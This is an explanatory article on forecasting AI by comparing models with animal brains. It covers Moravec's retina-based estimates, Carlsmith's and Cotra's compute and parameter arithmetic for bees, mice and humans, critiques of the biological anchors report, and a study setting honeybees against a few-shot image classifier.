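# Comparing AI models to bee and mouse brains in capability forecasting

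## How animal brains and computers are put on one scale

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have often compared machines with animal brains. They count something in the brain of a bee, mouse or human, count what they take to be the same thing in a computer or AI model, and see which animal's count the machine matches. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, ranked computers and robots this way for decades. Around 2020, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy did the same for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person.

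Two claims depend on such rankings, and either can be wrong without the other. The first is that a machine about the size of a bee's brain should be about as able as a bee. The second is that human-level AI will arrive by a particular date, because machines will have reached the size of a human brain by then. Even if size and ability do correspond, a forecaster who misjudges the price of computers will get the date wrong.

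### What to count

The size of a brain can be measured by counting its neurons, the cells that carry signals, or its synapses, the connections between them. Synapses are far more numerous and probably hold most of what an animal has learned. A neural network has parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Most parameters set how strongly one artificial unit acts on another, so analysts usually match one parameter to one synapse.

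The remaining yardstick is speed, or running compute, which is the number of operations per second that a brain or a model uses while it acts. It is usually given in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, though Moravec used MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. Some analysts also compare the total operations that go into learning, over an animal's lifetime or a model's training. A brain does not literally perform FLOPs, so its figure is the number of operations a computer would need to do the same job. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares estimating this figure to working out how many bricks would replace a steel bridge. One can show that some number is enough without finding the smallest number that would work.

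| Brain | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 10⁶ | about 10⁹ |
| Mouse | about 7×10⁷ | about 10¹² |
| Human | about 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The bee's neuron count is well established. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker and 1,150,000 for a drone, and *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* gives roughly a million in one cubic millimeter. The human figures are Carlsmith's, drawn from the neuroscience literature.

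Synapse totals for the two animals are rougher than their neuron counts. A standard textbook puts the average neuron at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which would give a bee 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ and a mouse 7×10¹⁰ to 7×10¹¹. The round numbers in the table are therefore at the bottom of the range for the bee and a little above the top for the mouse. They give the mouse 1,000 times as many synapses as the bee, although it has only about 70 times as many neurons.

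### Moravec's exchange rate

Comparing speeds takes an exchange rate between nervous tissue and computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took one from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each reports on edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

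1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling up the retina's 1,000 MIPS gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Divided among 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. At this rate, a 100-MIPS robot, such as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicle, corresponds to 100,000 neurons, so Moravec ranked it with a housefly.

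Naming the housefly was a mistake. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, the housefly has about 340,000 neurons and the fruit fly has 100,000. A factor of three hardly matters at this level of precision. Moravec also warned that 1,000 instructions a second would probably not be enough to simulate a real neuron. The figure applies to efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand or so neurons achieve together.

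He checked the estimate for a whole brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

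Moravec's successive estimates of the brain's computing power show how much the result depends on the scaling step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. He put the retina at 10⁹ operations per second in both later estimates, so the tenfold difference between them came from scaling by volume rather than by neuron count.

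Carlsmith tried other multipliers (mass, synapses, energy use) and found that Moravec's retina figure could yield anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The retina figure is itself open to doubt, because retinas also anticipate motion, adapt to changing light and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have trained two neural networks to predict the firing of individual retinal cells. Carlsmith roughly estimated that scaling these networks up to a whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's number. But predicting every cell's output is more demanding than finding edges, and Carlsmith gave these results little weight.

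### Guppies, lizards and the pace of AI

Moravec used his conversion between computing speed and brainpower to match future robots to animals. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for Scientific American, Moravec (1999) expected mobile robots as big as people by 2010, with abilities like a lizard's in many respects. They would run on about 5,000 MIPS and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. A mouselike generation at 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment, a monkeylike one at 5 million MIPS would rehearse its actions in simulation, and human-level machines would follow by 2040. In 2004, the self-navigating vehicles of his company Seegrid ran on about a billion operations a second, which Moravec rated as the brainpower of a guppy.

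Moravec's animal labels were loose, and his predicted dates changed. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) put a rat's brain at 50,000 MIPS but a mouselike robot at 100,000, and called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) had expected a thousandfold gain in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like competence possible. Robots' computers did go from about 1 MIPS to 1,000 by 2000, but by then he compared 1,000 MIPS to a guppy and expected lizard-like robots later.

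Computers reached the lizard's 5,000 MIPS well before 2010. High-end desktops had already reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, little more than two doublings short. Robots did not keep up, and in 2010 nobody sold a person-sized machine that could do the chores on Moravec's list. Households could buy a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, which typically bumped its way around the room without a map. A two-armed research robot at Berkeley could fold towels, but took roughly 25 minutes for each one.

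In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec said it would count against his view if some animal or human skills eluded robots even after the robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain. The missing lizard-level robot fits that description, if only as a delay. His hardware forecast was much more accurate. He expected cheap machines to reach 100 trillion instructions per second in the 2020s, and in 2020 Carlsmith cited a graphics processor that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and sold for around $10,000. Moravec had predicted a price of $1,000, and an instruction is not quite a FLOP, but this is close for a forecast made two decades earlier.

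The hardware arrived roughly on schedule, but the competence came late. Moravec (1998) had argued in *Power and Presence* that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and that AI stalled from 1960 to 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computers he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, Hanson argued, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should speed it up enormously. He also suspected a selection effect. Progress in chess, vision and speech had tracked hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by hardware, and had worked instead on problems limited by how much a program knew.

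Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation whose power per dollar doubles every year, reach human-level hardware in year 20. Firing all but ten and spending the savings on supercomputers moves that date up to year 14, but ten people could not get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Moravec still thought computing power was what set the pace of progress then, though he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more of it. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete because it lacked a rule for how research output depends on both people and machines.

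That seems right, and it weakens the forecast. Once trial and error counts as an input, the date when hardware matches a brain is at best the date when one obstacle goes away, because people may still not know what to run on the hardware.

### Counting signals instead

In the same peer commentary, the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg criticized Moravec's use of the retina to convert brain tissue into computing power. He argued that the retina is flat, highly specialized and very regular, so it may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex. His alternative estimate counted links between groups of cortical neurons and the spikes (electrical pulses) travelling along them. It came to 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the final computation is what matters, and that counting switching events gives little information about it.

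Open Philanthropy's work nevertheless leaned toward counting. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a budget built up from the brain's parts, which went on to inform the biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft forecast for the same foundation. In outline:

running compute = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first term covers signals crossing synapses. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a computer can imitate with a single addition. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike to leave room for finer detail, and guessed that an allowance of about the same size would cover learning. He used an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, mainly because each spike uses energy. According to one study he relied on, 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron of the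 human cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The second term covers the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with the simple on-off function that artificial networks use, 10,000 with a simplified spiking model, and a million with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of a neuron's electrical behavior. The total for a human brain ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software.

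The same formula works for smaller brains. With values from the middle of his ranges (0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike, 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron):

Bee: 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 + 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 3×10⁹ + 10¹⁰ = 1.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s

Mouse: 10¹² × 0.3 × 10 + 7×10⁷ × 10⁴ = 3×10¹² + 7×10¹¹ = 3.7×10¹² FLOP/s

Setting every value to the low or the high end of its range gives the spread (the human row assumes 10¹⁴ synapses).

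| Brain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 2×10⁸ | 1.3×10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Mouse | 10¹¹ | 3.7×10¹² | 2×10¹⁴ |
| Human | 2×10¹³ | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The estimate for each animal is uncertain by three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a high estimate for the bee exceeds a low one for the mouse. The ratio between them is less uncertain, because an error in, say, the computation per spike shifts both estimates in the same direction. A mouse comes out at between 70 and 1,000 bees whatever values one picks, as long as the neuron and synapse counts are right. A comparison between an animal and a machine keeps the full error in the animal's estimate, because the machine's operations are known. The bee estimate is also less certain because the firing rates come mostly from mammals, and insects may not share them.

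### Which animal is GPT-3?

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. If one parameter counts as one synapse, that equals the number of synapses in 175 bee brains, or less than a fifth of the number in a mouse brain.

One "beepower", a joke unit from machine learning, is a billion parameters. This also makes GPT-3 a 175-bee model, but the arithmetic behind the unit counts only the forebrain. In a bee that means the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in learning and memory, with about 140,000 neurons. Multiplying by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure borrowed from humans, gives about a billion synapses. This matches the whole-brain total in the table by coincidence, because the method counts a seventh of the neurons but assumes seven times as many synapses for each. For mammals, the two methods give different results. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, 175 billion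 parameters correspond to 25 million forebrain neurons, about as many as a hedgehog has. A mouse has around 14 million neurons in its cortex, so GPT-3 ranks above a mouse by this method, though it fell well short of one in the whole-brain comparison.

Another method compares the number of neurons in a brain with the number of artificial units in a model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with about 49,000 of the units that most resemble neurons. Its total of 4.7 million is about the number of neurons in five bee brains.

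Comparing running compute requires a different kind of choice, because the analyst has to pick how fast the model runs. To process one token (a word or a piece of a word), GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, about 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP. At ten tokens a second, this comes to 3.5×10¹² FLOP/s, almost exactly the middle estimate for a mouse brain. At one token every 27 seconds, GPT-3 would match the estimate for a bee, and at 3,700 tokens a second, a rate that a data center serving many users at once can exceed, it would match the estimate for a human. Unlike a brain, whose pace is set by its body, a model runs as fast as someone pays for.

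### If one neuron is a whole network

All these counts treat a neuron as a simple device. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested this assumption. They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Shallow networks failed, and in the version of the study published in 2021, a network needed five to eight layers to imitate the simulated neuron well.

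Carlsmith worked through the 2020 preprint, in which the network had seven layers, and put its cost at about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle allowance for a neuron was 10⁴. If every neuron needed that much, a human brain would come to 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, a mouse to 1.4×10¹⁸ and a bee to 2×10¹⁶, which would put the bee above the middle estimate for a human in the table. Parameters would suffer as badly. The imitating network has around nine million of them, so GPT-3 would amount to some 19,000 neurons, a fifth of a fruit fly. (For the bee this is a stretch, since the simulated cell was a mammal's.)

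There are good reasons not to redo the tables on this basis. Beniaguev and colleagues regarded their network as an upper bound and thought smaller ones might be enough. Most of the difficulty came from a single type of receptor. When they removed its effect from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Imitating a thing can also take far more computation than doing its job. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who does not understand a modern graphics processor and budgets one operation per transistor per clock tick. That person would estimate 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a chip that delivers 10¹⁴.

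A neuron's branching shape may also limit what it can compute. In Carlsmith's toy example, simulating a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and makes one decision takes 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten branches that each process their own share of the inputs raises the total only to 1,120. The saving in compute shrinks or disappears if a simulation has to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith still regarded processing within the branches as probably the largest uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions require.

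Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. This experiment would bear directly on the question, but Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very skeptical that it could succeed.

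## How Open Philanthropy used bees and mice to check a forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. No such system existed to measure, so Cotra estimated its size from the human brain. Her main scenarios assume that a transformative model will need about as much compute to run as a human brain, adjusted for how much better or worse engineers are than evolution at building such systems. She used bees and mice to help set that adjustment. No model in 2020 was as large as a human brain, but some were as large as an insect's, so she could check whether they performed as well as insects.

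### From brain size to a date

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain, in line with Carlsmith, and set the model's compute ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words for a language model. This unit avoids a problem with GPT-3, whose rank among animals depended on how fast it was run. A model that runs a thousand times faster also reads a thousand times as many words per second, so its compute per subjective second stays the same.

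Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. Typical neural networks of the time performed 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and she expected a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. That allows 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centered her estimate on 3×10¹⁴, which is within the usual range for synapses in a human brain.

A scaling rule then turns size into training compute, the total number of operations spent on making the model learn:

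training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of such stretches of experience that a model of that size needs. Cotra estimated it from earlier training runs and from theory, with K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. For a horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the central values give:

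10¹⁶ × 3.2×10⁴ × 1,700 × (3×10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2×10³⁵ FLOP

Her own median for this case is 3×10³⁴. She ran the rule on whole probability distributions, so single values only land in the neighborhood. She had three scenarios of this kind:

| Scenario | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3×10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long horizon | about 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

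According to a 2022 explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gave these scenarios 65% of the weight in her forecast. She gave most of the rest to estimates based on the human genome, a human lifetime and all of animal evolution.

To get a date, she projected when someone could pay for that much compute. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, which proved too pessimistic about algorithms. She also expected the largest training budget to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

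Model size enters the rule through both F and P. A model ten times larger needs ten times the compute for each second of experience and about six times as much experience, so training it takes roughly 60 times the compute. At Cotra's rates of progress, that delays the date by about five years, or seven once budgets have reached their ceiling. The horizon matters much more, because the medians for the short and long scenarios are seven orders of magnitude apart. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

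Animals also influenced that choice. Bees, mice and crows can learn tricks their ancestors never needed, and Cotra suspected that evolution had improved this ability over many generations. If so, finding a model that learns as efficiently might require horizons as long as an animal generation, which lasts months or years.

Cotra also used bees and mice to explain why no model in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3×10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With a one-hour horizon, training would take about 2×10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. (The formula printed in the report has 10¹¹ in place of the number of parameters, but her total is correct for 3×10⁹.) How this hypothetical model compares in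 size with an animal's brain depends on the measure. It has as many parameters as three bees have synapses, while its running compute is a tenth of what Cotra assumed for a mouse.

### Where the factor of ten came from

Cotra supported the adjustment partly by comparing existing models with animals whose brains use a similar amount of compute and asking which seemed more impressive. She thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, about as sophisticated as a bee, whose brain uses about as much compute. GPT-3 used somewhat more, and she rated it above a bee. Taken alone, these comparisons suggest that engineers in 2020 were doing roughly as well as evolution and that the brain estimate needs little correction. But they were mostly impressions, because bees and these models do different tasks.

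The other support came from Paul Christiano, who had compared human devices with the organs or organisms that do similar work. His results included these:

| Device | Natural counterpart | Measure | Device compared with nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency | 10 times better |
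| Solar panel | Fast-growing water plant | Time to repay its energy cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Fuel-making plant | Liver | Time to repay its energy cost | 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

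Christiano concluded that human-made devices are typically 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts in energy or mass, and a further 2 to 4 orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost. He had expected the gaps to be larger and less regular.

The regularity depends a good deal on the choice of measure, which moves solar panels across five orders of magnitude. They beat leaves at converting sunlight, but they take about 4,000 days to produce the energy used to make them, while the fastest water plants can double in half a day. Some of the inputs were also very rough. Christiano guessed that a kidney uses half a watt because kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass. The same method would give the brain less than 2 watts, but he put it at 20. For the fuel-making plant, his notes give a payback time of 20,000 hours against 12 for a liver, a ratio of more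 than 1,000, but his table lists 100.

The graphics chip row is the closest to AI, and its comparison depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. A V100 delivers about 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is 300 times as efficient. Christiano reduced that figure by about a factor of ten, partly because the chip works at higher numerical precision than a brain probably needs. Carlsmith's full range for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives a ratio between 3 and 30,000 before that reduction.

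From comparisons like these, Cotra got a figure of about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. This is a factor of about 300 and the middle of Christiano's typical range. The model in her forecast is only ten times the size of a brain because she also weighed other evidence. The animal comparisons pointed to near parity. She also guessed that a transformative model would save about one order of magnitude because it needs only the skills that are useful in today's economy, whereas evolution had to equip people for survival in the wild. Evolution had far more time than engineers have had, but engineers can plan ahead and copy nature, and she thought these advantages roughly canceled out. She then settled on a factor of ten by judgment and widened the uncertainty around it by two orders of magnitude.

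If she had applied the full 2.5 orders of magnitude, training would have taken about 500 times more compute, and her median would have been roughly seven to eleven years later. The comparison with bees therefore affected the forecast, even though the formula has no term for it.

### Karnofsky's check

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He explained that the factor of ten allowed for the possibility that "digital brains" are less efficient than human ones. He also considered whether the report's way of measuring size fit existing AI systems. He wrote that a large model from before 2020 was in the range of a honeybee's brain, and that GPT-3 was "a bit smaller" than a mouse's. He thought the report was fully consistent with what AI systems could do then and over the previous decade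 or two.

Karnofsky sized models by matching parameters to synapses, which is why he ranked GPT-3 below a mouse. Cotra applied the factor of ten to the compute needed to run a model, so the gap is smaller on Karnofsky's scale. Her transformative model has 3×10¹⁴ parameters, only three times the 10¹⁴ synapses he gave the human brain.

For insects, Karnofsky cited a comparison by Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, who concluded that AI could probably match the most impressive bee abilities Costa had found. For mice, Karnofsky offered no comparison of abilities. He instead compared GPT-3 with a person and found that it wrote somewhat like someone who puts no more than a second of thought into each word. GPT-3 had less than 0.2% as many parameters as a human brain has synapses, so if it was close to matching even hasty human speech, the report may have overestimated the model size needed.

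Karnofsky similarly wrote that if models turn out more capable than animals with brains of similar size, the forecast may overestimate how large a model must be to automate something like science, and that it may underestimate this size if they turn out less capable. He leaned toward thinking the report was too conservative overall, but his best guesses about dates were close to Cotra's.

One of Cotra's footnotes complicates the rule. She expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new tasks to be much better than a mouse at learning, but worse at many of the things a mouse does to survive and reproduce. A mouse's neurons evolved to handle all of those jobs, while a developer can train a whole model for one. Because she expected such a model to beat a mouse at a single skill, that result would be weak evidence that her size estimate is too high. The rule works better when the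 comparison covers a broad range of skills, or a skill the animal also needs to survive.

### Is there a constant gap?

Using dialysis machines to estimate the size of an AI model only makes sense if engineers lag behind evolution by about the same factor in every field. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the report enough to adopt its timeline with small changes, but he doubted this assumption. He found it hard to see why the gap should be constant when the mechanisms in each field are so different, and he thought one short document was weak support for the claim.

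Shah said that to persuade him, someone would have to fix in advance which measures count, and explain why the comparison should be between the size of a brain and the size of a network when it could equally be between the compute each uses to learn. He also wanted more devices, more careful estimates, and the exercise repeated for 1950 or 2000, because if the gap is the same for all these technologies at any given time, they must improve at similar rates.

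Christiano's notes contain enough history for a rough version of that last test, and the result is unfavorable. He estimated that computer chips had become about ten times more energy-efficient every five years since 2000. Camera sensors improved little between 2003 and 2008. If chips were 10 to 100 times worse than the brain when he wrote, they were thousands of times worse or more at the turn of the century. Two technologies that improve at such different speeds can be equally far behind nature only temporarily.

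Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the report, shared Shah's worry. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of Yudkowsky's wider critique concerned assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. That defense applies less to this worry, because Cotra did use the gap between natural and engineered systems when she chose the model's size.

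David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem in a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra needed to know how good machine learning algorithms were in 2020, and kidneys, leaves and chips have little to do with that. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of the same reference points would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. The chip row does change over time, but it tracks hardware, which Cotra already covered with a separate price trend. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

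The objection matters because Cotra's forecast starts from 2020 algorithms and then halves the compute requirement every two to three years. If the starting figure would fit the algorithms of 2000 or 2040 just as well, it could be wrong by 20 years of progress in either direction. At 2.5 years per halving, 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of about 250.

The best case for the inference starts with a theory that Shah himself sketched. Evolution and human engineering both search through possible designs, and both are far from the best possible design. If each search has a general strength, and the space of designs is large and complicated enough, the difference in strength might produce a similar gap between their designs in very different fields. This would apply only to measures that both searches were optimizing, which would justify dropping some awkward rows, such as the energy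 needed to make a chip. Cotra also needed some number for the adjustment, because leaving it out would have meant assuming that AI designs in 2020 were exactly as good as evolution's, and she had no better evidence for that.

That is a reasonable defense of a wide range, but it does not answer Schneider-Joseph's objection. Even a constant gap between devices and organs would not show how advanced learning algorithms were in 2020. The animal comparisons can, because AlphaStar and GPT-3 were built with the algorithms of their time, and someone making the same comparison in 2000 would have had much weaker programs to compare with a bee. The bee comparison was therefore the more relevant of Cotra's two supports, but in 2020 nobody had yet tested a bee and a model on the same task.

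## The test of honeybees against image classifiers

Eleni Shor's *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021) checked Cotra's claim about bees on a task that both bees and AI models had attempted. Karnofsky cited the study under the name Guille Costa. Using only published work, Shor paired a honeybee experiment with an image classifier and estimated how much computation the bees and the classifier each used to classify one image.

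### Why few-shot classification

The task was few-shot classification, or sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Doing this well takes some skill at learning, and Shor reasoned that a model with enough of that skill could teach itself the jobs that would make it transformative. Arithmetic would be a useless test. A person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers, but that ratio does not help estimate the size of a transformative model.

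Shor still called the theoretical case for the task "not very strong". An animal may do well because evolution has equipped it to recognize the images, in which case its score reflects inherited knowledge more than learning. Researchers can control what a model has seen before a test, but not what a bee has inherited. They could choose a task that evolution never selected for, but then they would have no reason to expect the brain to do it efficiently, just as people are inefficient at arithmetic. Shor thought sorting photographs fell between these extremes but admitted that this was debatable. The main reason for choosing the task was that researchers had published results on similar tasks for both bees and models.

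Shor had several bee experiments to choose from. Bees can learn to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones (about 85% correct), to pick out photographs of particular human faces, and to distinguish Monets from Picassos. Shor rejected the symmetry task as too simple and the face task because it was not few-shot. The painting task was nearly suitable, but its images were less like those AI researchers use to test their models.

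### Four pictures at the end of a maze

Shor settled on an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They built a maze with three chambers. In the first, a bee saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in it. From the second, it could see four more pictures through a transparent wall. These were at the far end of the third chamber and showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Each picture had a tube in the middle, and only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube a bee landed on as its answer.

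During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. Every ten minutes the researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures, so a bee could not succeed by remembering a place. Testing began after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. Some tests used new pictures but still required an exact match. Others required a match by category, which the researchers had never trained the bees to do. A bee that saw one landscape at the entrance had to find a different landscape at the far end.

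| Test | Visits | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, training pictures | 1,132 | 60% |
| Exact match, first new set | 797 | 62% |
| Exact match, second new set | 383 | 61% |
| Match by category, three other sets | 799 | about 60% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The category test resembles a few-shot test for AI, because the four pictures on the wall provide one example of each category and the sample is the image to classify.

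The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. When all the pictures were identical, five bees chose at random, so they were not finding the sugar by smell. In separate training, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, choosing correctly 63% to 78% of the time (chance was 50%), so they were grouping pictures they could distinguish. However, the sugar stayed in place during the three category tests, and each bee made about 28 visits in each test, so it had some chance to learn during them. To limit this, the researchers kept each bout of testing to about two visits per bee, with at least 40 minutes of ordinary training between bouts.

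Shor attributed the bees' low score of 60% on exact matches to poor eyesight. Shor estimated that a bee's eye has a resolution of about 100×100 pixels and that each picture, seen from the second chamber, covered only about 20×20 of them. This assumes that the bees chose from a distance. The bumblebees in *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* scanned part of a pattern from close up before landing or leaving, and did not appear to decide from a distance. If the honeybees did the same, they saw more detail than Shor assumed.

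Bees can also make a visual task easier by the way they inspect it. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed honeybees on a test that seemed to require the concepts "above" and "below". The bees inspected the parts of each pattern in sequence, which turned the test into a simple discrimination task. Nobody has shown that Zhang's bees had a similar shortcut, but we can't tell from their score alone how hard the problem was for them.

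### The classifier

Shor compared the bees with a model from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). In this model, a neural network turns each image into a list of features, and a simple classifier uses those features to draw boundaries between categories. Lee and colleagues trained the network on tens of thousands of small practice tasks, each with five categories. They then tested the model on five new categories, giving it one example of each before it classified further images.

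The images came from CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in 100 categories, from apples to wolves. The model was right 72.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. (That version also trained on the categories normally set aside for tuning. Without them it scored 72.0%.)

The bees had only four options, which makes guessing easier. To convert their score, Shor modeled a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one per category, all with the same error rate. A set that scores 60% with four categories would score about 55% with five. A cruder rule, in which the right answer has to beat each wrong one independently, gives 51%, so the result doesn't depend much on the method.

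The model was clearly more accurate, though Shor suspected that the bees' pictures were harder to tell apart, since the two kinds of flower looked much alike. Other models on the same test scored up to about 90%. Shor picked this one because its score was closest to the bees'.

### Operations per image

Lee and colleagues did not report how much computation their network uses. Shor started from a better-documented network, ResNet-18, which needs about 5×10⁸ FLOP for a 112×112 image, and scaled it down for fewer layers (12 instead of 18) and fewer pixels:

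5×10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7×10⁷ FLOP per image

Shor's own figure is 2×10⁷, because the printed formula has 122 where it should have 112. The difference hardly matters.

For the bee, Shor took the middle estimate for the whole brain, 1.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and counted only the third of it that the mushroom bodies occupy, since these handle learning and much of vision. The time per image came from the maze. About ten bees made two visits each in ten minutes, or one visit every 30 seconds, and only part of a visit goes into choosing. Shor guessed five seconds, "somewhat arbitrarily":

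1.3×10¹⁰ × 1/3 ≈ 4×10⁹ FLOP/s

4×10⁹ × 5 seconds = 2×10¹⁰ FLOP per image

So the bee uses about 1,000 times as much computation as the model.

The model's side of this ratio is wrong by a factor of about 50. Shor noted that counting operations directly from the network's description would be more accurate, but did not know how to do it. Lee and colleagues list four blocks of layers with 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters. Adding up the multiplications these blocks perform on a 32×32 image gives about 520 million, each paired with an addition. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) lists 525 million such pairs for a nearly identical network. Each pair counts as two FLOP, the convention in *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), so the model needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image.

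Scaling down from ResNet-18 failed because that network does most of its computation after shrinking the image, while Lee and colleagues' network runs its whole first block at full resolution. When Wibowo and colleagues made another network shrink the image less, its computation rose almost sixfold with no increase in parameters.

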